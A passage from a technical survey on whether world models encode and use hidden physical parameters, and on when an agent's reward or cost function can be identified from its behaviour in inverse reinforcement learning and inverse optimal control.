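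Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the weight of contact frames in the touch loss. As they lowered the weight from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness readout fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. The mass and drag readouts changed by less than 0.1. Each setting had only one training run, but such a steady decline is hard to attribute to chance.

The networks could store more. Training one to output the parameters directly, alongside its usual predictions, raised the readout to 0.73 for mass, 0.46 for drag and 0.92 for stiffness. The ordinary objective had done little to make the network keep them in a readable form.

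That drag readout of 0.46 is higher than the supervised estimator's 0.41, so the estimator's score is not an upper limit on what the recordings reveal. The gap is larger for stiffness. The estimator scored −0.03 with images as its only sensor, but a world model that received only images reached 0.43 once it had to predict touch. The estimator received only the object's trajectory, extracted from the images, whereas the world model also saw the finger. The finger's motion during contact probably revealed how hard the object was pushing back.

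### Longer forecasts and free glides

A quantity can also matter more when a model has to predict further ahead. Without drag, an object moving at 0.5 units per second travels 0.025 units in one step and 0.4 units in sixteen, so its velocity affects the longer forecast much more. In one comparison of models that received only images, adding forecasts 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the velocity readout from 0.30 to 0.64 and the position readout from 0.85 to 0.99. Three separate next-step forecasts with the same total training weight gave a velocity readout of only 0.39, so the gain did not come merely from having more predictions to learn from.

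The drag scores in the table are low partly because they come from windows with contact, which rarely include a free glide, where drag shows most clearly. On pure glides, the supervised estimator recovered drag from images alone with an R² of 0.99. The world model that received and predicted every sensor also gave a far better drag readout on glides than on contact windows, though its R² was still well below 0.99.

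This model's forecasts used drag more accurately than its readout suggests. In 0.8 seconds, an object that starts at 1 unit per second glides 0.66 units if its drag is 0.5 per second, but 0.24 units if its drag is 4. The model generally predicted too short a glide, but the predicted distance fell with increasing drag at almost the correct rate. The forecast dependence was 1.04, where 1 matches the physics and 0 means the forecasts do not change with the parameter.

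The model's vector may store how far the object will travel, which could explain the difference. That distance depends on speed as well as drag, so recovering the drag would require dividing by the speed, which a linear probe can't do. A linear probe's poor recovery of a parameter is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores it.

### Can a model encode a parameter and not use it?

A model can also encode a parameter but mispredict its effect. Tan and colleagues gave some models extra training targets that expose the parameters. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the object's speed over four steps of gliding, which equals −0.2γ. A probe could then read drag almost perfectly on glides, but the model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would travel further.

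The researchers compared three models on tests designed to make each parameter matter. All three models received the object's position and velocity, and one also received the true parameters. The mass test compared a 16-step push with no push. In the drag test, the finger released a moving object. The stiffness test compared the peak force from a push with the peak force from a retreat.

| Measurement | Baseline | Extra physical targets | True parameters supplied |
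|---|---|---|---|
| Mass readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass dependence of the predicted effect | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Drag readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag dependence of the forecast | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Stiffness readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness dependence of the predicted effect | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to read from the models, but the forecasts changed far less. Results for stiffness were better because the models were already predicting peak force.

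Making mass readable did not make the predicted effect of a push more accurate. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no effect, the baseline's error was 0.68 and that of the model with extra targets was 0.72. Supplying the true parameters reduced the error only to 0.65. All three models did worse than always predicting the average effect, which would have scored 0.51.

To find out why, Tan and colleagues froze the models and trained new forecasting networks on top of them. One version learned to predict the embedding that would follow each action sequence, and another learned to predict the difference in the object's displacement between pushing and not pushing. On the model with extra physical targets, the second version cut the error from 0.34 to 0.19 and raised the mass dependence from 0.18 to 0.60. They conclude that the forecasting objective limited accuracy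 more than the contents of the internal vector did.

The same change on the baseline model also lowered the error to 0.19, but the mass dependence was only 0.06. A model can therefore forecast fairly accurately while barely using mass. Testing whether a model uses mass requires varying the mass and checking whether the forecast changes correctly, because neither the readout nor the average error shows this. *The Objective Decides* (2026) reports a similar gap in learned dynamics models, where a probe may decode a conserved quantity that has no causal role in the model's predictions. The size of the gap predicts how the model behaves outside its training distribution.

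### Force on real robots

The pattern for inputs and targets also appears in data from real robots. RH20T is a public dataset of robot manipulation, with camera images, the robot's pose and readings from a wrist force sensor. It doesn't record the mass or stiffness of the objects, so Tan and colleagues tested force instead. They trained on 2,947 episodes from one robot and evaluated on 12 tasks not included in training.

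| Model | Current force, R² | Force 0.4 seconds later, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Receives images, predicts embeddings | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Receives images, also predicts pose and force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Receives images, pose and force, predicts embeddings | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Receives images, pose and force, also predicts pose and force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Untrained, receives images, pose and force | 0.91 | 0.38 |

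The current force can be read from even an untrained network, because its random weights pass the sensor reading through. Training on embeddings alone destroyed this information, but adding force as a target preserved it. For future force, the best model matched a recurrent network trained directly on the sensor history, which scored 0.46.

Training a model to predict something can make it extract information from its inputs, but only if the inputs contain that information. In PokeWorld, a model could learn about stiffness from images if it was trained to predict touch. On the real robot, training a model to predict force from images did not make force readable on new tasks, perhaps because a low-resolution image shows too little of how hard a gripper is pressing.

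These experiments did not test larger models. The models have about five million weights, and PokeWorld is two-dimensional with only three hidden parameters. Tan and colleagues note that larger visual models may give better readouts without special targets. They suggest next testing a model with separate variables for whatever stays fixed throughout an episode.

Reale and Russell (2022), in *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters*, train a recurrent world model to make each prediction twice, once with its current memory and once with its memory from a random moment in the same episode. Information about gravity is useful in both predictions, but the object's position at one moment is useless at another, so training pushes the memory to hold only what is constant.

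The tests of this method used three simulated environments, with gravity, motor strength, payload mass and air temperature as hidden parameters. A simple classifier or regression trained on this memory with only 30 labelled episodes estimated the hidden parameter more accurately, and earlier in the episode, than one trained on an ordinary model's memory. These tests are easier than PokeWorld because the model observes the rest of the state and only one parameter is hidden at a time. Shuffling the memory does not help with a parameter that barely changes the predictions.

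### Adding physical targets

If a model keeps what it has to predict, engineers can add the quantities they care about as prediction targets. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* with PSG-JEPA, which extends LeWorldModel. During training, one small network uses each embedding to predict the robot's joint angles, gripper state, and hand position and orientation. Another predicts how much the joint angles changed between two embeddings. The researchers discard both networks after training, so running the finished model takes no extra compute.

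On a simulated robot arm that moves cubes, a probe's estimates of the gripper's yaw (horizontal rotation) had a correlation with the true yaw of at most 0.11 for LeWorldModel and 0.98 for PSG-JEPA. Training LeWorldModel to infer the action between successive images did not improve the yaw estimates. Yan and colleagues argue that actions are an ambiguous training target over longer intervals because different sequences of actions can produce the same overall movement.

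Yaw was one of the training targets, so the improvement mainly shows that the encoder could extract it from the images. Gripper velocity was not a target, but its correlation with a linear probe's estimate still rose from 0.44 to 0.69. However, none of these quantities is a hidden parameter in the way mass is. A robot can measure its own joint angles throughout training, but it usually has no sensor for the mass of an unfamiliar object.

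Yan and colleagues also report better planning and robot policies. For the planning test, they froze the encoder and trained a separate planner on its embeddings. The result shows the embeddings are useful to a planner, but it doesn't test whether the world model's own forecasts use the added information, which is where PokeWorld's extra targets fell short.

### Building physical structure into the forecast

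Another response is to constrain the part of the model that produces the forecasts. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares physical targets used only in training with mechanics that generate the forecast. With built-in mechanics, a parameter influences the forecast through an equation, so the model is less free to store the parameter without using it.

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* reported that general physical structure can make the remaining laws identifiable. The models' designers specified the general form of the equations, a channel that can remove energy but not add it, and how an adjustable parameter enters the equations. The models, which have only about 9,000 weights, learned the energy function, the couplings and the rate of energy loss from the data.

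In simulations of charged particles in a ring, the model learned a loss rate of 0.481 when the true rate was 0.5, and 0.000012 when no energy was lost. Without the energy-loss channel, it could not fit the system that loses energy. When the channel could also add energy, the model learned a small negative loss rate for the system that conserves energy, which means the modeled system would slowly gain energy.

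The model can also answer questions about parameter values outside its training range if the designers specify how the parameter enters. In the simplest form, the rate of change is

θ g(z) + h(z)

where θ is the parameter, z is the state, and g and h are functions that the model learns. Suppose that in some state the rate is 5 when θ = 1 and 7 when θ = 2. Then g is 2 and h is 3, so the rate at θ = 10 must be 23. A model without this assumption could fit the same two values with a formula that contains θ², which would give 71 at θ = 10. Collecting more data at θ = 1 and θ = 2 would not show which answer is right.

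The experiments match this reasoning. The structured models predicted the effects of new values of gravity and other parameters, while unstructured models of the same size did no better than chance. When the designers had not specified how a parameter enters the model, as with an exponent in a power law, errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than on familiar data. The paper describes the model as refusing such questions, but a user who doesn't know the right answer may not notice these errors.

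This approach also needs more prior knowledge than a robot usually has about an unfamiliar scene. In the fluid simulation, the designers gave the model the value of gravity, so it did not infer gravity from the motion. An incorrect assumption can hide what the data would otherwise show. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) warns that imposing physics too rigidly can suppress the effect a researcher hopes to find.

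### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion has become a test of whether accurate prediction leads a general-purpose network to a physical law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on examples of gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

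F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces.

Its force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted these predictions in five samples of solar systems and found a different, wrong formula each time. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

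The simple method had an advantage, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star. Positions alone therefore don't reveal the force, which is proportional to that mass. But the researchers had provided the correct force at two moments in each test orbit. Under Newton's law, if the force is 4 at distance 1, it must be 1 at distance 2, whatever the masses are. In another test, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses, but the best-fitting formula, m₁/e^r, was still wrong.

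A lack of variety in the orbits does not explain the failure either. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* gives an example where it would. A spring-like force that grows with distance can produce exactly the same circular orbit as gravity. The laws differ for a planet released from rest at twice the orbit's radius, which falls to the original radius in a sixth of an orbital period under the spring law and about two fifths under gravity. Vafa and colleagues, however, trained on ellipses of many shapes and sizes, which rule out the spring law.

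### Did the test erase what the model knew?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the further training destroyed knowledge the transformer already had. They repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe to the frozen model. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's estimates of force correlated at 0.91 with the true values. After they trained the whole model further, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached 0.45, so force was easier to read from the frozen model than from the inputs themselves.

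The further training also weakened the encoding of speed and distance in the layers that changed most. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, since every star in their copy of the training examples had the same mass. This explanation fits the test in which Vafa and colleagues used only our own solar system. It explains the five wrong formulas less completely, because the model that produced them was trained further on 9,000 systems with stars of varied masses.

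Further training can also exaggerate how much a model originally encoded. In a supernova simulation, the original models predicted the next state badly, and linear probes failed to recover the gas's internal energy from them. Training a whole model on energy labels cut the average error from 140% to 18%. But the model learned to estimate energy during this training, so the result shows little about what it encoded beforehand.

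Both results could be right, because the two teams measured different things. A probe shows that force can be decoded from the frozen model. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model relies on Newtonian quantities when it learns a new task. PokeWorld shows that a model can encode a quantity without using it correctly, so a correlation of 0.91 does not establish that the transformer computes forces to predict orbits.

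Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, identify another method that it could use. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with forces. A network that sees many past positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve without calculating a force. The researchers trained transformers on simulated orbits and varied the number of past positions that each could use:

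| Past positions available | Readout of force, R² | Readout of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When observations are closely spaced, the last two positions give the planet's velocity, and the next position depends on that velocity and the acceleration due to gravity. A network limited to two positions has to work out the acceleration, which makes force useful to it. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse, which averages out noise, and forecasts were more accurate with the longer window. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the ellipse. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

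Shortening the window works here because every simulated star has the same mass. Two positions reveal the planet's velocity but not how strongly a star of unknown mass pulls on it. If the star's mass varied, the network would need at least three positions to measure the acceleration, so a window short enough to discourage curve-fitting could be too short to reveal the hidden mass.

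## Can an agent's goal be recovered from its behaviour?

A model can forecast an agent's next action by learning its habits, without learning its goal, just as a network can forecast an orbit by continuing an ellipse, without calculating the force that shapes it. The difference matters when circumstances change. If a driver turns left at a junction every morning and that road closes, an observer needs to know the destination to predict what the driver will do instead.

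In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of an optimal controller could work out the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimizes, a problem called inverse optimal control. Stuart Russell raised the same question for reinforcement learning in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published some of the first algorithms for it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this history and proves exactly what cannot be determined from behaviour under one widely used model of choice.

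### Goals as rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. It usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, so if γ is 0.5, a reward of 8 three steps away counts as much as a reward of 1 now. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

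Suppose an agent moves between two rooms. At each step it can stay or switch, and its reward depends only on the room it is in. The agent always goes to room 1 and stays there. If it is acting optimally, we can conclude only that the reward in room 1 is at least as high as in room 2. Rewards of 5 and 4 fit this behaviour as well as rewards of 1,000 and 0, because an optimal agent takes the better action however small the difference.

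Ng and Russell showed that the reward functions that make a given policy optimal are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal. If the reward may also depend on the action, another trivial solution gives a reward of 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

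### What a softmax agent reveals

An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more about its goal than one that always takes the better action. Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Q(s,a) is the immediate reward f(s,a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the temperature λ sets how random the choices are. At a temperature of 1, an agent takes an action whose Q is higher by 1 about 2.7 times as often as the alternative. The frequencies of the agent's choices therefore show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is better.

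An agent chooses this way if it maximizes its reward plus a bonus for randomness. Write v(s) for the value of state s, which is the discounted total of rewards and bonuses that the agent expects from there. The softmax rule is then

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ]

Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives the reward:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. Suppose an observer knows the environment, γ and λ, and has watched long enough to know the policy π exactly. The only unknown on the right is v. Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of v gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function.

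The proof adds γ E[v(s′)] to both sides, which gives Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Since v(s) is the same for all actions in a state, it cancels in the softmax rule and the result is π again. The proof must also show that v is the value function of this reward, which follows because the equation for the value has only one solution when γ is below 1.

Counting parameters gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk values. The policy has k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, so n degrees of freedom remain in the reward.

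In the two-room example, let the discount be 0.5 and the temperature 1, and let the reward depend on the action as well as the room. Suppose the agent stays or switches with equal probability in both rooms. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, and two choices of v give these rewards:

| Action | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | −0.693 | −0.193 |
| Switch from room 1 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
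| Stay in room 2 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Switch from room 2 | −0.693 | −1.193 |

An agent with the first reward is indifferent to everything. An agent with the second gains an extra 0.5 by leaving room 1, but it ends up in a room worth 1 less, and at a discount of 0.5 this loss cancels the gain. The two agents behave identically, so learning from either one would give a world model no evidence for one reward over the other. If the discount falls to 0, the value of the next room no longer affects the second agent's choice, and it leaves room 1 with probability 0.62, while the first still leaves with probability 0.5.

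The observer's knowledge of λ also matters, because doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, just as doubling both mass and friction leaves a glide unchanged.

### Changing the discount or the environment

Changing the discount or the environment can reveal hidden rewards, much as varying the input revealed a hidden parameter in the control theory examples. At discount 0, the second agent's choices show that leaving room 1 gives 0.5 more reward than staying. They don't show how the rewards in room 1 compare with those in room 2, because the agent ignores any reward it would get after moving. At discount 0.5, the agent is indifferent between leaving room 1 and staying, so the value of being in room 1 must be 1 higher than that of being in room 2. Together, the two policies determine all four rewards, except for the same constant added to each.

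Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general test. Suppose two softmax agents share a reward function but have different discounts or environments. The formula for the reward must give the same answer for both, which means that

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

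for every state and action. These are linear equations in the 2n unknown values of v₁ and v₂. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. The one missing rank corresponds to the constant, which no policy can reveal.

For the two rooms, the matrix must have rank 3, and it does whenever the two discounts differ. Observing the same agent again at the same discount gives a rank of only 2, however long the observation lasts. Jamming the door between the rooms, so that both actions leave the agent where it is, raises the rank to 3 even at the same discount.

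A small change may satisfy the test but be of little practical use. At a discount of 0.49, the second agent leaves room 1 with probability 0.5025. An observer would need about 40,000 choices just to reduce the sampling error to the size of the difference from 0.5, compared with about 17 at discount 0. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies and transition probabilities make results unreliable in such poorly conditioned cases.

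A known deadline can replace the second discount. Suppose the agent has two choices left and nothing after them counts. With the second reward, it leaves room 1 with probability 0.5 on the first choice and, if it is still there, 0.62 on the last. With the first reward, both probabilities are 0.5. Cao and colleagues prove that one agent's behaviour before a deadline determines its reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the agent can reach every state before the deadline, and its actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. The observer must also know any reward the agent receives at the end.

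An assumption can also rule out the second reward function. If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the room, the equal probabilities at discount 0.5 already imply that the two rooms have equal rewards. This inference works only because the observer assumed that staying and switching give the same reward.

### What no change of environment reveals

Some parts of a reward stay hidden because the agent can't influence them. Suppose a sailor enjoys sunshine but can do nothing about the weather. A bonus for sunny days raises the value of every action equally, so it never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, we cannot identify the reward however many agents and environments of this kind we observe. The bonus would affect the sailor's choices if the sailor could move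 to a sunnier country.

Predicting behaviour does not always require knowing the full reward. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank test for whether every reward that fits two observed agents leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment. The test succeeds if watching an agent in the third environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards further.

In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid while wind pushed it in random directions. The agent could not influence the wind, so its reward could not be identified. But after observing agents under four wind distributions, the researchers could train an agent that behaved optimally under a new distribution. Observing more agents did not narrow the set of possible rewards further.

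Another simulation modelled a firm choosing how much to invest while its productivity changed at random. The state had 400 possible values, so identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. The researchers then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. This reduced the unknown reward to three weights, which the same data determined exactly.

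### Choosing environments to reveal a reward

An experimenter who can design environments needs few of them to recover an agent's goal. Amin and Singh's two-stage method assumes an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and it lets the experimenter decide where each action leads.

The first stage is a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair has the higher reward. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst state.

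The second stage places every other state on a scale between the worst state and the best. In each state, the agent can either stay or accept a gamble that leads to one of those two. If it refuses an even gamble, the state's reward is at least halfway up the scale, and the next gamble offers better odds. Each environment halves the uncertainty about every state at once.

With 1,024 states, the method needs 27 environments: 10 for each of the two tournaments and 7 more to determine every reward to within 1% of the scale. In general, the number of environments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. Only the zero point and unit of the scale remain unknown, and these never affect an optimal agent in this setting. However, if the agent is indifferent between all states, its arbitrary choices can look like a preference.

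Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh describe a maze where an agent always takes the shortest path to a location x, sometimes passing through y. This behaviour doesn't show whether the agent finds only x rewarding or y as well. When the experimenter adds walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y instead. If its discount factor is 0.8 per step and it stays wherever it arrives, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 implies that y's reward is at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x's.

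They also simulated a grid of 100 locations, in which one location had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The experimenter could change the grid only by adding or removing walls. With a single maze, even the best of many methods misjudged some location's reward by more than 5. They instead propose choosing, at each stage, the maze that guarantees the largest reduction in the set of possible rewards. They prove that this greedy strategy needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy to achieve nearly the same reduction.

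### Which ambiguities matter later

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists, for different kinds of data, the changes to a reward function that can't be detected from that data. The paper lets the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action.

One such change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor. The added terms cancel along any path, except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Shaping therefore never affects behaviour at that discount factor, regardless of which states the actions lead to.

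The two reward functions for the rooms differ by this kind of shaping, with Φ(1) = −1 and Φ(2) = 0. Jamming the door distinguishes them only if the agent receives the 0.307 for trying the door, in which case it will try the jammed door with probability 0.62. If it receives the 0.307 for arriving in room 2, both actions have the same result once the door is jammed, and it will try the door with probability 0.5 under either reward function. Changing the discount distinguishes them in both cases.

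Another undetectable change redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each has the same average as −54 for A and 56 for B, so the agent behaves the same way under both. If the probability of A rises to 0.6, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages −10. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change at all, a learned reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly can have any average for that action in the new environment. This result doesn't hold if the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state and action.

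The table shows whether each change to a reward could affect what an agent does, assuming that the process never ends:

| Change to the reward | Same environment | New discount | New effects of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | No | No | No |
| Multiply by a positive number (optimal agent) | No | No | No |
| Potential shaping | No | Yes | No |
| Redistribute among outcomes, keeping the average | No | No | Yes |
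| Other changes that keep the same actions best (optimal agent) | No | Yes | Yes |

If the agent can end an episode, even a constant may matter, because a bonus for every step is a reason to keep going.

An optimal agent may also avoid much of its environment. Its behaviour then reveals little about the rewards in the states it never visits, except that they can't be high enough to justify going there.

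Asking a person to compare behaviours can reveal more about their goal than watching them act. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short stretches of behaviour and makes mistakes more often when two stretches have similar total rewards. With unlimited comparisons, including ones between single steps, the error rates determine the reward for every possible transition. Comparisons without mistakes reveal less because they show only how the stretches rank. But the result holds only if the errors follow the assumed pattern exactly.

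### Inferring a goal from part of a trajectory

An observer often sees only part of what an agent does. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) give a rank test for whether that part is enough to recover the agent's goal. They assume that the agent minimizes a weighted sum of known features, such as effort and distance from a target, and that the observer knows the system's dynamics.

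Suppose an agent at position x wants to reach 0, and each move u changes its position by u. Each step costs qx² + ru², where x is the position after the move. The agent starts at 4, moves by −2 to reach 2, and then by −1 to reach 1. If its moves are optimal, a slight change to either one can't reduce the total cost. This gives two equations:

r(−2) + q(2 + 1) + p = 0

r(−1) + q(1) + p = 0

The number p, called a costate, represents the effect of the current position on all later costs. The observer doesn't know p, but subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates it and leaves −r + 2q = 0. The weight on distance is therefore half the weight on effort. An observer who ignored the future and set p to zero would wrongly get a ratio of 2/3 from the first equation and 1 from the second.

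The general method collects these equations into a recovery matrix, with one column for each feature weight and one for each state variable's costate. With r features and n state variables, if the matrix has rank r + n − 1, the fragment determines the weights up to a common factor. Each observation adds one equation per input, so with m inputs the fragment must contain at least (r + n − 1)/m observations. The example has two features, one state variable and one input, so it needs at least two observations.

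Longer observation does not always help. Once the agent has reached 0 and stopped, every new equation is 0 = 0. Jin and colleagues also prove that if two different combinations of the candidate features explain the whole trajectory, the matrix can never reach the required rank. If the rank is r + n, no combination of the features fits, so the observer has left something out.

Earlier methods that ignore what happens after the fragment needed 25 observations when the observations began at the first step and 60 when they began at the third. When the observations began after the system had nearly settled, these methods converged on wrong weights, one of them negative, and recovered the correct ones only if the observations continued to the end. The new method needed about 20 observations from any starting point.

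In one simulation, a two-joint robot arm minimized a weighted sum of squared torques. Three observations would in principle be enough to recover the weights, but with noise levels of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, the method needed on average about 65, 101 and 289 observations from a trajectory of 2,000. Adding four irrelevant features at the middle noise level raised the number from 101 to 414. The recovered weights stayed within about 0.3% of the true values, but the method had a perfect model of the arm.

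### Excitation conditions for inferring goals

In *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, Zhang and Ringh (2022) specify how varied the behaviour must be. They consider an agent with known linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. They require its starting states to cover every direction, and its longest planning horizon to be at least one step longer than the number of state variables. Under these and some technical conditions, their estimate converges to the true cost despite noise.

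If the dynamics are unknown, the observer must learn both the dynamics and the agent's goal, which may require different data. For example, a recording that fully shows how a car responds to its controls may not show where the driver wants to go. *3DIOC* (Qu, He and Duan, 2024) uses one recording with persistently exciting inputs to represent the system, and another of the agent behaving optimally to infer its cost function. The second recording must pass its own rank test.

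*Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) gives a local test for whether every small change in the cost weights would alter the observed behaviour. The test resembles a check on Fisher information. An agent whose motor runs at full power throughout would fail it, because a slightly different goal would not change what the agent does.

Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, try to learn both the dynamics and the goal from optimal behaviour alone. As before, a fixed feedback rule would not be enough to recover both. If x′ = ax + bu and the agent always chooses u = −x, then x decays at rate 1 whether (a = 0, b = 1) or (a = 1, b = 2).

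A deadline resolves the ambiguity. If the agent's final position isn't penalised, it makes less and less effort as time runs out. When its feedback rule has weakened to u = −0.5x, x decays at a rate of 0.5 in the first system and stays constant in the second. Yu and colleagues prove that such changes determine the dynamics if and only if the feedback rule varies in every input direction. With a single input, any variation is enough in principle. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses the feedback rule's full course over time, in this case to recover an unknown penalty on effort along with the other penalties.

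*A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) accepts any cost function that reproduces the agent's feedback rule, rather than trying to recover the true one. It assumes the data are varied enough to identify that rule. This is enough to imitate the agent in the same setting, but different cost functions that reproduce the rule may give different predictions if the dynamics change.

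An observer who knows a system's dynamics perfectly may still be unable to determine the agent's cost function. Yu and colleagues show that when a system has fewer inputs than state variables, a form of potential shaping can move some of the cost between the trajectory and the final state without changing the agent's behaviour. They rule this out by assuming that the final cost is a known multiple of the running cost, and they need a further condition to guarantee a unique answer. An observer who assumes the wrong multiple could reproduce the agent's behaviour and still misjudge how much the agent cares about its final state.

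## What if the agent's beliefs and rationality are unknown as well?

Methods for inferring a reward function usually assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses, for example that it acts optimally or follows the softmax rule. They also assume that the agent understands its environment. Real agents can have false beliefs and make systematic mistakes, and an observer who allows for this has more ways to explain the same behaviour.

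### How goals, beliefs and decision rules compensate

Suppose an agent can pay 2 to open a box that may contain a prize. If the agent believes there is a prize with probability p and values it at R, opening the box is worth pR − 2 on average. The agent follows the softmax rule with temperature λ, and it opens 73% of the boxes. At least three explanations fit:

| Belief p | Value R | Temperature λ | Boxes opened | Opened if the agent sees a prize inside |
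|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 73% | 99.97% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 73% | 95% |

Watching more choices of the same kind would not tell these explanations apart, because the belief and the value affect the choice only through their product, just as mass and friction affect a glide only through their ratio. Showing the agent the prize tells them apart by setting p to 1, but only if the agent believes what it sees.

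*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student probably wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. But a student who wanted to finish even later and overestimated the work would have behaved the same way. An observer might also conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

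### One policy, many goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses "planner" for whatever turns an agent's reward function into its policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

Even an observer who knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, and so can predict every action, cannot rule out any reward function. For each reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

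Suppose someone walks to a café every morning, including Mondays, when it is closed. Each of these explanations predicts exactly the same actions:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What a helper who believed it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Values coffee | Plans well but forgets about Mondays | Remind the person about Mondays |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward | Leave the person alone |
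| Reversed | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Get the person to do anything else |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces the observed policy regardless of reward | Nothing in particular |

An observer who knows that an agent is rational can resolve much of the ambiguity about its reward by changing the environment. This does not help when the agent's beliefs and rationality are also unknown, because each explanation of the agent's behavior can be extended to match whatever it does in the new environment.

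### Why simplicity does not select the right explanation

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

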